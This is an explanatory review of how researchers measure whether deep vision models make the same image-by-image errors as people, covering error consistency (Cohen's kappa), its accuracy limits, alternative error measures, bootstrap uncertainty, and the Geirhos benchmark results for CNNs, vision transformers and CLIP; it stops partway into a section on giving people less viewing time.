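# Human-like and non-human-like errors in deep vision models, and what they reveal about how models generalise

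## What it means for a model to err like a person

People and computer vision models can recognise everyday objects about equally well, and since the late 2010s researchers have studied whether they also make mistakes on the same images. For example, a person and a neural network might each name the objects in the same 100 silhouettes (solid black shapes of cats, trucks, bottles and so on) and each get 75 right. They might miss the same 25 silhouettes, or they might miss entirely different ones, in which case exactly one of them would be wrong on half of the images. A model errs like a person to the extent that it fails on the same images as people and gives the same wrong answers.

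The task in this example is image classification, which means choosing one label from a fixed list for each image. Much of the field developed around ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its best-known version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 images for testing. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recount how a network named AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4 percent, down from 25.8 percent the year before. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's top five. Deep neural networks won every later edition until the competition ended in 2017.

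A deep neural network is a very large set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels images correctly, but nobody specifies which features of the image it should use. AlexNet was a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, so a filter for stripes responds to stripes anywhere in it. A vision transformer (ViT) splits the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, a design that spread quickly after 2020. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text together. Some VLMs match pictures to descriptions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images. Others, such as commercial multimodal assistants, answer questions about an image in words.

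### Why researchers use odd images

Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to comparing errors because observers make so few on them. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports that people and CNNs both score around 96 percent on plain ImageNet photographs, which amounts to six or seven errors per observer on 160 photographs. At 75 percent accuracy, an observer makes 40 errors on 160 silhouettes, which is enough to start checking whether two observers' errors overlap.

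Researchers therefore use out-of-distribution images, which differ statistically from the training images but still have a correct label. Examples include silhouettes, sketches, and blurred or noisy photographs. The images must be hard enough to cause errors but not so hard that people guess, because errors made by guessing don't show how a person sees. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) excludes from its benchmark scores any condition in which people's average accuracy is below 20 percent.

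Unusual images can also distinguish between rules that give the same answers on familiar ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, position or the number of white pixels. Each rule would also work on new pictures of the same kind, so testing on those pictures could not show which one the network used. When the researchers broke the link between position and label, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position. Varying the size of the objects would have revealed a reliance on counting white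 pixels in the same way. Position was a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

Whether an image is "out-of-distribution" depends on the model's training set, though. A silhouette is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but this is harder to judge for a model trained on much of the web. The 2021 team thought CLIP's training set was unlikely to include many of their exact distortions, but likely to include a fair number of greyscale and low-contrast pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) offers a newer set of out-of-distribution images, designed for models trained on web-scale data.

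It is even harder to say how far an image lies from what a person has seen before, because a lifetime of seeing is not a finite training set that anyone could inspect. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ranking distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy. The score is the change in average human accuracy between undistorted and distorted images, divided by the spread of human scores on the undistorted images. The change is measured on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. Blur and noise therefore count as equally severe when they lower human performance equally, regardless of the software settings used to produce them.

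### The sixteen-category task

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail the experimental design behind much of the human data. An image appears on a screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask for another 200 milliseconds. The observer then clicks on one of sixteen categories. Five are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six are household objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). The choice is forced, so an observer who is unsure has to guess, and a blind guess has a one in sixteen (6.25 percent) chance of being correct.

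The image is shown for 200 milliseconds to allow only a single glance, because under natural viewing the eyes jump to a new point roughly every 200 to 250 milliseconds, as *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) notes. Vision scientists call the recognition people achieve in such a glance core object recognition. The mask is meant to limit feedback, which the brain sends from later visual areas to earlier ones. A standard CNN or ViT has no such feedback, since its signals run once from image to label. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) invokes the "interruption theory" of masking for a similar set-up. According to this theory, the mask cuts off processing of the picture before feedback can modify it.

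The match is approximate. A mask reduces feedback but doesn't eliminate it, and people might well do better with more time. Durations also vary between laboratories. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024), for example, uses 300 milliseconds for the image and 300 for the mask. The reasoning behind the short exposure also fits a CNN better than a multimodal model that writes several sentences before it answers.

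For the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of images, with between four and ten people per set. Vision laboratories usually test a few observers on many trials each, in conditions where experimenters can control the screen, the viewing distance and the observer's attention. Everyone working on a given set saw the same images. The 2018 experiments had shown different images to different people, which doesn't distort averages but makes it impossible to compare which images each person gets wrong, so the 2021 team had to collect those data again. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) takes its human responses from the 2021 collection.

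The networks' answers also need adjusting, because a network trained on ImageNet returns a probability for each of 1,000 labels, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds, while most people who see a German shepherd just say "dog". *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) started with the 91 everyday categories in MS COCO, another image collection, and matched ImageNet labels to them using WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of which other things. Sixteen categories were unambiguous and had plenty of pictures. These cover 227 of the 1,000 labels, and the comparison ignores the network's probabilities for the rest.

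How to combine the probabilities within a category matters more than one might expect. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues added them up. Later papers take the average:

score(category) = (1/n) × Σ p(label | image)

where the sum runs over the n labels that belong to the category. Suppose a network gives 0.2 percent to each of 100 dog labels and 8 percent to each of two elephant labels. Adding up gives dog 20 percent and elephant 16 percent, so the network's answer is "dog". Averaging gives dog 0.2 and elephant 8, and the answer is "elephant".

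The case for averaging comes from Bayes' rule. If training treats all 1,000 labels as equally common, a category with a hundred labels starts with fifty times the prior weight of a category with two. The categories are equally likely in the experiment, and dividing by the number of labels gives them equal prior weight. The 2021 team could instead have retrained the network's last layer on the sixteen categories, but decided against it because retraining involves many choices that could bias the comparison.

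### Equal accuracy, equal errors, equal strategy

People who call a network's vision "human-like" often confuse three claims about how the network and a person respond to the same images. Equal accuracy means only that both get the same number right. Equal errors means that both fail on the same images or, more strictly, that they also give the same wrong answers. If a person calls the silhouette of a bear a dog and the network calls it a truck, they fail on the same image but give different wrong answers. Equal strategy means that both reach their answers in the same way.

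Accuracy and likeness to people can even conflict. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scores each model's answers to silhouettes twice, against the true category and against the most common answer among ten observers. If most of the ten mistake a bear's silhouette for a dog's, a model's answer of "dog" lowers its accuracy but raises its agreement with people.

The difference between errors and strategy is less obvious. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann distinguish a decision rule, the mapping from each input to an output, from a strategy, the process that produces the output, including the cues it uses. They illustrate this with two sorting algorithms. Quicksort picks one item from a list, puts smaller items on one side and larger items on the other, and repeats the procedure on each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both always return the same ordered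 list, so they implement one decision rule by two strategies, and someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which algorithm was running.

A program that shuffles the list at random, by contrast, will usually return something that neither sorting program would, which shows that it works differently. Likewise, if two vision systems reliably fail on different images, they are not using the same strategy, but failing on the same images does not prove that they are. In the paper's words, similar errors are a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies. Researchers still disagree about how strongly shared errors count as evidence of a shared strategy.

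The stars and moons are an easier case than the sorting programs. Going by shape and going by position are different decision rules that agree on familiar pictures, so a well-chosen new picture will separate them, whereas Quicksort and Mergesort give the same output for every list. Nobody knows beforehand which of these cases a vision model and a person will resemble. Much of the research therefore concerns generalisation strategy, the strategy a system applies to images unlike those it learned from. Shape bias, for instance, measures whether a system goes by an object's outline or by its surface texture.

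The interest in single responses is older than deep learning and goes back to David Green's work on hearing. In 1964, he published on the consistency of listeners' judgements. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, mostly used averages, such as the percentage of faint tones that listeners detect. Green wanted a "molecular psychophysics" that would predict a person's response to each stimulus. He also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to judge models of perception once they became advanced enough.

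In *A profile analysis model*, Berg (1992) related each sound to the listener's response, trial by trial, and could then estimate how much weight the listener gave to each frequency. Percentage correct would not reveal these weights, since two listeners can reach the same percentage with quite different ones. *Beyond accuracy* extends Green's programme to pictures with a measure called error consistency, which is the agreement between two observers on which images they get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement their accuracies would produce by chance.

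### What hangs on the answer

In vision science, whether a network errs like a person affects what it can be used for. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish a tool, which is a means to an end, from a model, which is a concrete instance of a theory. A network that sharpens microscope images is a tool and only has to work, but one proposed as a model of human object recognition has to reproduce human behaviour, including mistakes, ideally image by image.

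Equal accuracy is weak support for such a proposal. If the person and the network each miss 25 of the 100 silhouettes, and their failures do not overlap, the network would score 100 percent and the person zero on a test using only the 25 that the person missed. A test using only the 25 that the network missed would reverse the scores. The tie at 75 percent therefore depends on which silhouettes are in the set. Wichmann and Geirhos make a similar argument, and add that such a selection would be impossible if people and networks recognised images in similar ways. They also want a model to help explain what it predicts, which a network with millions of weights does not do merely by matching human errors.

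The other reason is practical. People use their own experience to anticipate one another's mistakes. They know, for example, that fog and bad light make things hard to recognise. This helps them predict a machine's mistakes only if the machine has trouble with the same things. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A radiologist going by which scans looked difficult would have had no reason to expect these errors.

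Human-like errors are not always desirable, however. In medicine, the aim may be to do better than people. And when a doctor checks a model's readings, it helps if the two misread different scans, because a scan that both misread goes uncorrected.

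## How agreement in errors is measured

Suppose a person and a model each name the objects in the same 100 silhouettes. The person gets 80 right and the model 70. Both are right on 62 images and both are wrong on 12.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Here, two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. The person and the model agree on 62 + 12 = 74 images, so their observed agreement is 0.74. High agreement is expected, because any two observers who are usually right will agree on most images. In an example from *More Accurate, Less Human*, two observers who each score 95 percent and make independent errors still agree on 90.5 percent of the images.

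### Correcting for chance

Chance agreement is the agreement to expect if each observer's errors fell on images independently of the other's. If the person's accuracy is p1 and the model's is p2, both are right on a share p1 × p2 of the images and both are wrong on a share (1 − p1) × (1 − p2). Adding the two gives

chance = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

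κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here κ is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32. A κ of 1 means the two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different images.

The formula for measuring agreement in errors is Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960. Researchers in psychology and medicine use it to check whether two raters sort the same cases into the same categories. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong, rather than to the answers themselves.

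Disagreements can be easier to think about. The person and the model disagree on 26 images, whereas independent observers with the same accuracies would disagree on 38. The ratio, 26/38, is 0.68, which is 1 − κ. A κ of 0.32 therefore means about a third fewer disagreements than expected by chance. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports its comparisons of people and vision-language models as a ratio of this kind.

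### How accuracy limits κ

The person and the model in the example could not reach a κ of 1, because the person gets ten more images right than the model and so they must disagree on at least ten. If they disagreed on only those ten, both would be right on 70 images and both wrong on 20. Observed agreement would be 0.90 and κ would be 0.28 / 0.38, or about 0.74. At the other extreme, they would both be right on only 50 images and never both be wrong, which gives a κ of about −0.32.

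Geirhos and colleagues show that observed agreement between two decision makers with accuracies p1 and p2 must lie between |p1 + p2 − 1| and 1 − |p1 − p2|. They acknowledge that κ corrects for accuracy but still depends on it.

The maximum possible κ is very low when accuracies are far apart. In the 2020 data, ten people averaged 87 percent on line drawings, while ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 14 percent. With those accuracies, κ cannot exceed about 0.05, even if people also recognised every drawing that the network got right. The study's near-zero values for line drawings are therefore weak evidence about whether people and networks got the same drawings wrong. Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison, because people averaged 75 percent and ResNet-50 scored 54 percent, which puts the maximum at about 0.56.

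Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is 0 when one observer makes no errors and the other makes at least one. If the model gets every image right, it agrees with the person exactly when the person is right, and the chance formula predicts the same amount of agreement. If both observers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined.

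So a model that keeps getting more accurate must eventually become less consistent with people by this measure. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* calculates this trade-off for the 17 image sets of the 2021 benchmark. The highest possible κ with the human observers is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 percent, and the maximum falls toward 0 as accuracy approaches 100 percent. People average 0.43 with one another, and the best model in the paper, a CLIP network that receives filtered images, reaches 0.38. The maximum can exceed the agreement between people because an ideal set of answers could follow the majority of observers on each image, whereas people also make errors of their own.

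This may look like a flaw in the measure, since a model can score lower for being more accurate. The paper suggests that the trade-off may be more fundamental, arguing that a machine with superhuman accuracy is bound to use features that people do not use, and so should behave differently from them. That may be so, but κ alone cannot show it, because the cap on κ falls whatever features the machine uses. A κ value should therefore be reported with both accuracies.

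### κ as shared difficulty

There is another way to write κ that makes its meaning clearer. For each image, let m be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let h be the share of people who are right. With a single person, h is also 1 or 0. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that the difference between observed and chance agreement is exactly twice the covariance of m and h:

κ = 2 × Cov(m, h) / (1 − chance)

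The covariance is the average of m × h minus the product of the two averages. In the example, m × h is 1 on the 62 images that both get right, so the covariance is 0.62 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.06. Doubling it gives 0.12, and dividing by 0.38 gives 0.32 as before.

The covariance is positive if the model does better on the images that people find easier. κ therefore measures how far the images that are hard for people are also hard for the model, regardless of why they are hard. For example, the silhouette of a bottle seen from above is just a disc, and it would raise κ for almost any two observers who both failed on it and did well on other images.

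This version can also compare a model with a whole panel of people at once. Geirhos and colleagues instead calculate κ between the model and each person, then average the results. The choice hardly matters in practice, since the two methods' results never differ by more than 0.013 for the 45 models in *More Accurate, Less Human*.

### Comparing the wrong answers

κ depends only on whether answers are right or wrong. A bear that the person calls a dog and the model calls a truck adds as much to their agreement as a bear that both call a dog. This would not matter in a test with two options, where there is only one wrong answer to give, but the sixteen-category task has fifteen.

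In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) liken comparing errors to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who both miss a question may have misunderstood the material in the same way or in different ways, and the wrong options they chose help show which. If they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, although the questions might also be misleading.

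Their first measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers get wrong. It applies Cohen's formula to the labels:

misclassification agreement = (same label − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here "same label" is the share of joint errors on which the person and the model give the same wrong answer. Chance is the sum, over all labels, of the share of joint errors on which the person uses that label times the share on which the model uses it.

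Suppose that on the 12 joint errors the person and the model each answer "dog" six times, "knife" three times and "truck" three times, and that their answers match on six images. The share of matching labels is 0.5. Both answer "dog" so often that many matches would occur by chance, and the expected share is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Misclassification agreement is then (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2. Without the correction, two observers who tended to choose the same label when unsure would look more alike than they are.

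The result is based on 12 of 100 images, and on easy images there may be almost no joint errors to compare. Xu and colleagues calculated both measures for pairs of people and models on 14 of the benchmark's image sets. Many pairs had high κ and low misclassification agreement, and others had the reverse. The first pattern came mostly from sets of heavily distorted images on which both observers did badly. The researchers suspect that these sets contain too few images that only one observer can recognise, which would make κ high even if the two observers work differently. The reverse pattern came mostly from sets on which both observers were accurate and so made few joint errors. Xu and colleagues advise caution in interpreting either measure by itself.

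Class-level error divergence, their other measure, compares overall habits of error instead of answers to particular images. One first counts, for each true category, how often an observer gives each wrong label. For bears, say, this might be "dog" six times and "elephant" twice. Turning the counts into proportions gives a distribution of errors for each category and each observer. The two observers' distributions are then compared using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. The final score is a weighted average over the categories:

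divergence = Σ w(category) × JSD(person's errors, model's errors)

In their 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues use a weight w that is the category's share of all the errors the two observers make. In the 2024 version, the weights were raw error counts, so the total grew with the number of errors.

If the person mistakes bears for dogs six times and for elephants twice, and the model mistakes them for dogs twice and for elephants six times, the divergence for bears is about 0.19. In practice it would be lower, because the researchers add 0.5 to every count before calculating proportions, so that a label that never occurs doesn't get a probability of exactly zero. With sixteen categories and only eight errors per observer, this lowers the divergence to about 0.08. Two observers can therefore seem more similar than they are when errors are few.

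Class-level divergence can compare observers even if they saw different images. It works on old studies that published only a confusion matrix, a table of how often images of each category receive each possible label. It can also compare people's errors on blurred images with their errors on noisy ones, for example. The measure leaves out correct answers because two accurate observers have nearly identical confusion matrices simply from being right most of the time.

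*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant of κ for language models. This variant counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account the probability a model gives to each option.

### κ as a copying probability

What does a κ of 0.32 amount to? Klein and colleagues offer a concrete interpretation. Imagine that on a share c of the images the model copies the person's result, so that it is right if the person is right and wrong if the person is wrong. On the remaining images it is right or wrong independently of the person, with the same accuracy. The two always agree on the copied images and agree at the chance rate on the others, so

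observed = c + (1 − c) × chance

Substituting this into the formula for κ gives κ = c, the same agreement we would see if the model had copied a share c of the person's results. The copying is hypothetical, and the same κ could arise in other ways.

This interpretation is exact if the two accuracies are equal. If they are not, κ is c multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch:

κ = c × 2p(1 − p) / (1 − chance)

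where p is the accuracy of the observer who supplies the copied results. In the worked example, the factor is 0.32 / 0.38 = 0.84 if the model copies the person, which makes c about 0.38. If the person copies the model, the factor is 0.42 / 0.38 = 1.11 and c is about 0.29. The same answers and the same κ thus correspond to two different copying probabilities.

The factor equals 1 whenever p is 0.5, so Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right half of the time. κ can then be read as the share of human results that the model copies, whatever the model's own accuracy. However, the model's accuracy still caps κ. Half of the results it copies are wrong, so a model that is right on 90 percent of such images can have copied at most 20 percent of the person's results, and its κ cannot be higher than 0.2.

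### How many images a comparison needs

A few images can change κ a lot, so researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate its uncertainty. A computer draws 100 images at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form a confidence interval. For the worked example, the interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The data would therefore fit both a model that agrees with the person little more than chance predicts and one that agrees with the person more than people usually agree with each other.

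Klein and colleagues criticise earlier work for reporting κ without such intervals. They use the copying model to estimate, before an experiment, how wide the interval will be. They choose two accuracies and a true κ, simulate answers, and see how much the measured κ varies. With a true κ of 0.5 and 400 trials (each one response to one image), the 95 percent interval is still about 0.2 wide. That is roughly the size of the difference between human–human and human–model consistency in the 2021 study.

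The intervals are wider when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent. With few trials, the bootstrap estimates in those ranges are also too low on average, because some of the random draws contain no errors by one of the observers, which makes κ 0.

To test whether a κ differs from zero, researchers simulate pairs of independent observers. The simulated accuracies vary within a range that is plausible given the data, because the true accuracies are unknown. The p-value is the share of simulated pairs whose κ is at least as far from zero as the measured one. In a comparison of a CLIP model with people, κ was significant in most of the benchmark's conditions, but some values near zero were not.

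They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer and choosing images on which accuracy is around 75 percent and no higher than 90 percent. Each condition in the 2021 benchmark has 160 to 640 images. The 75 percent target conflicts with their other recommendation, that people should be right half the time. κ is easier to interpret as copying at 50 percent, but 75 percent is usual in psychophysics because experimenters want to keep people motivated and still see enough errors. An experimenter who chooses 75 percent still has to work out the mismatch factor for each model.

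### What survives re-analysis

Klein and colleagues then applied the bootstrap to the 2021 benchmark, which compares 52 models with people. To calculate a model's final score, the benchmark averages its κ with the individual observers for each condition, such as one level of blur, then averages over the levels of each distortion, and finally over the 17 image sets. The researchers resampled the images 10,000 times and repeated the whole calculation each time.

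The main finding of 2021, that people are more consistent with one another than models are with people, held up. The ranking of the models was less certain. A CLIP-trained vision transformer came first, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Results for a single distortion can be much less certain than the overall average, as the researchers show for phase scrambling, which shifts an image's components relative to one another.

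The paper tested how reliable the ranking as a whole was by comparing the original order with the order in each resampling, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. The average τ was 0.88. The paper describes this as an 88 percent chance that a pair keeps its order, but by its own definition of τ the figure is 94 percent, since 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so around 80 pairs switch order in a typical resampling. The broad order is fairly stable, but a difference of one or two places means little.

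Two models may differ detectably even when their intervals overlap. All the models are tested on the same images, so some of the chance variation from the choice of images affects them alike. *More Accurate, Less Human* notes that resampling the difference between two models gives a tighter result than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. Resampling might show that some neighbours in the ranking differ.

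Some of the gap in κ between people and models could come from unequal accuracy rather than from where the errors fall, and resampling can't fix this. People's accuracies are usually close to one another's, while a model's may be far from theirs, so the cap on κ is often lower for a person and a model than for two people. Klein and colleagues reject dropping the conditions with the largest mismatches in accuracy because these differ between models, so each model would face a different test.

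They also examined Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how closely they match brain recordings and behaviour. One of its behavioural scores takes the κ between a model and people in the 2021 human data and divides it, in each condition, by the κ between people. Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, so the researchers could not resample them. Instead, they undid the division to recover each model's κ and used the copying model to generate answers with that κ. They had to guess each model's accuracy, so they used the middle of the range consistent with its κ.

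Among the 30 models with the highest κ, a CLIP-trained vision transformer again came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. The intervals were narrower when the researchers assumed that each model had the lowest possible accuracy, which they consider the most optimistic case.

### The human ceiling

A model's κ with people is hard to judge without knowing how well people agree with one another, which researchers call the human ceiling. For the silhouettes, *More Accurate, Less Human* reports a ceiling of 0.489, the average over all 45 pairs of ten observers. Individual pairs range from 0.150 to 0.812, so two people's errors can be almost unrelated or very similar.

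Comparing a model with the panel's average but people with each other in pairs might favour the model, because an average is less noisy than one person's answers. To check, the researchers compared each person with the average of the other nine. Mean agreement was 0.487, ranging from 0.313 to 0.616. This was almost the same as in the pairwise comparison, so the model gets no advantage, at least for these silhouettes.

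The ceiling also depends on how people see the images. Kang and colleagues had 100 people answer questions about pictures online, using 960 image-question pairs from ten existing benchmarks. Each question had two possible answers. The picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person wanted, and the question appeared either only after the picture or both before and after it.

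They then measured κ between each participant and the majority of the others. When people had only a glimpse of the picture, κ was 0.37 if they read the question afterwards and 0.39 if they knew it beforehand. With unlimited time, it was 0.51, or 0.63 if they also knew the question beforehand. The pictures and questions were the same in all four conditions, but a κ of 0.5 would be well above the human ceiling for a glimpse and well below it for people who had unlimited time and knew the question beforehand.

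## Experiments that compare errors image by image

In 2020, people and convolutional networks agreed little more than chance would predict on which images they got wrong. In 2026, four commercial models agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another, but only on a set of 80 silhouettes. The experiments between those dates used different models, images and viewing times, so their κ values are hard to compare.

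### Convolutional networks in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet with ten people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The images included silhouettes, line drawings and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. An answer to a cue-conflict image counted as correct if it matched the shape.

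They also tested CORnet-S, a network inspired by the brain. It has recurrent connections, which feed signals back so that the network processes an image in several steps. Its developers called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain pathway that handles object recognition, because of its results on Brain-Score. The average κ values on the cue-conflict images were:

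| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's errors were no more similar to people's than those of ResNet-50, a standard CNN without recurrent connections, or the 2012 model AlexNet. Its highest κ with any of the ten people was below the lowest κ between two people. But its errors were very similar to ResNet-50's.

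The κ values between people and networks are low in large part because their accuracies limit how high κ can be. People matched the shape on 77.5 percent of the images on average, and ResNet-50 on 18 percent. With those accuracies, κ could not have been higher than about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half of the maximum. The network differed from people mainly because it usually classified images by texture, and the accuracies alone show a gap that large. A CNN trained on images with altered textures had a shape bias of 81 percent and reached a κ of 0.195.

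The team also tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors. These networks did so on silhouettes, where accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in κ, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings. On ordinary photographs the relationship was negative, though only two people had taken that test and there were few errors to compare.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs were very likely using different strategies. The silhouettes are the best evidence for this because the accuracies were closest there, but the gap was also narrowing on those images. The result is now dated because it describes small networks trained on 1.2 million photographs.

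### Networks agree with one another

The researchers were more surprised that, in all three experiments with unusual images, two CNNs agreed with each other more than two people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Networks from the same family agreed somewhat more than networks from different families, but agreement was high in both cases.

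The networks' agreement with one another shows that their errors are systematic. Their κ with people is low because these errors fall on different images from people's, not because each network makes its own random errors.

The pattern extends beyond CNNs. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, another CNN, and with a small vision transformer that had learned from the same photographs:

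| Image set | ResNet-50 and VGG-16 | ResNet-50 and a small ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Stylised images | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Stylised images are photographs rendered in the style of a painting. On every set, κ is lower between the CNN and the transformer than between the two CNNs, but most of these values would still be high for two people. The team suspected that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts.

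High agreement between networks makes combining them less useful. Engineers often combine several networks by majority vote, which helps most if the networks fail on different images. If two networks have a κ of 0.7 or more, one will rarely correct the other's errors.

### More data and more accurate models

The 2021 study was much broader than its predecessor. Its 52 models included 24 standard CNNs, as well as vision transformers, networks trained without labels, networks trained to resist deliberately manipulated images, and models trained on up to 940 million images. The best of them matched or beat people on most of the image sets, at least when people had only 200 milliseconds to look.

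Agreement on errors improved much less. People average 0.43 with one another on these sets, and no model reached 0.3:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M (a ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (a ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
| ViT-L | 1 million | 71% | 0.222 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
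| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student, a CNN trained largely on labels generated by another model, was by far the most accurate of the 52 models. Yet its κ was lower than ResNet-50's and about the same as AlexNet's.

The averages combine two groups of image sets that gave different results. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ with people. On the other twelve, which included noise, low contrast, rotation, false colours, stylised images and several kinds of scrambling, the best models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

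Texture does not fully explain the split, because stylised images have misleading textures and still fall in the group of twelve. It could explain the other group, since silhouettes, line drawings and blurred images lack fine surface detail and cue-conflict images make it misleading, so a model can only do well on them by using something closer to what people use.

The cap on κ probably contributes to the split too. Suppose people are right on 75 percent of the images. A model that is right on 50 percent can have a κ of at most 0.5. The maximum rises to 0.88 if the model improves to 70 percent, but falls back to 0.5 if it reaches 90 percent. Improvement therefore raises the cap on sets where models trail people and lowers it on sets where they are ahead, which matches the split. Finding out how much of the split the cap doesn't explain would require comparing models with matched accuracies.

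The cap can't explain all the results, however. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL were the first models to agree more with people than with the standard networks. Accuracy and κ also sometimes moved in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to a cap. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with small alterations designed to fool it. Among five versions of ResNet-50, κ rose from 0.178 without adversarial training to 0.240 with the strongest form, while accuracy fell from 54.5 to 50.1 percent. Learning without labels did not help, although some researchers had thought it would make networks more like people. The eight networks trained this way had κ values between 0.138 and 0.180.

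### What makes CLIP different

CLIP had the highest κ. It differs from a standard CNN in its amount of training data, its architecture and its training objective, which is to match pictures with their descriptions. The 2021 team tried to find out which of these differences raised κ.

The amount of data alone seemed unlikely to explain why CLIP's errors were more human-like, because Noisy Student was trained on almost as many images and made much less human-like errors. However, the two models also differed in their training signal, since a model generated Noisy Student's labels for those images, while CLIP's descriptions came from the web.

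Better labels were another possible explanation, since about 6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong and CLIP was not trained on them. The researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result, once with CLIP's top answer for each image and once with its full set of probabilities. Neither network was noticeably more robust or more consistent with people than an ordinary ResNet-50.

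The remaining possible explanation was the training objective. A version of CLIP with the same objective but a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer did poorly on most of the distortions. The team concluded that neither objective nor architecture was enough alone and that the two must interact. In these tests, they did not train CLIP's vision transformer on CLIP's own images with a different objective, which would have been the most direct check.

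A regression across all 52 models also gave mixed results. Models with large training sets had higher κ values, as did transformers, to a lesser extent. The training objective had no clear effect by itself, but it changed how much a larger training set raised κ. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in κ. This study, too, is now dated, because CLIP was its only vision-language model and it predates the assistants that answer questions about images in words.

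### Giving people less time

The 200-millisecond exposure rests on the assumption that a standard network processes an image as people do at a first glance. If so, people should make errors more like a network's when they have less time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with computer-generated objects rotated away from their normal upright position.

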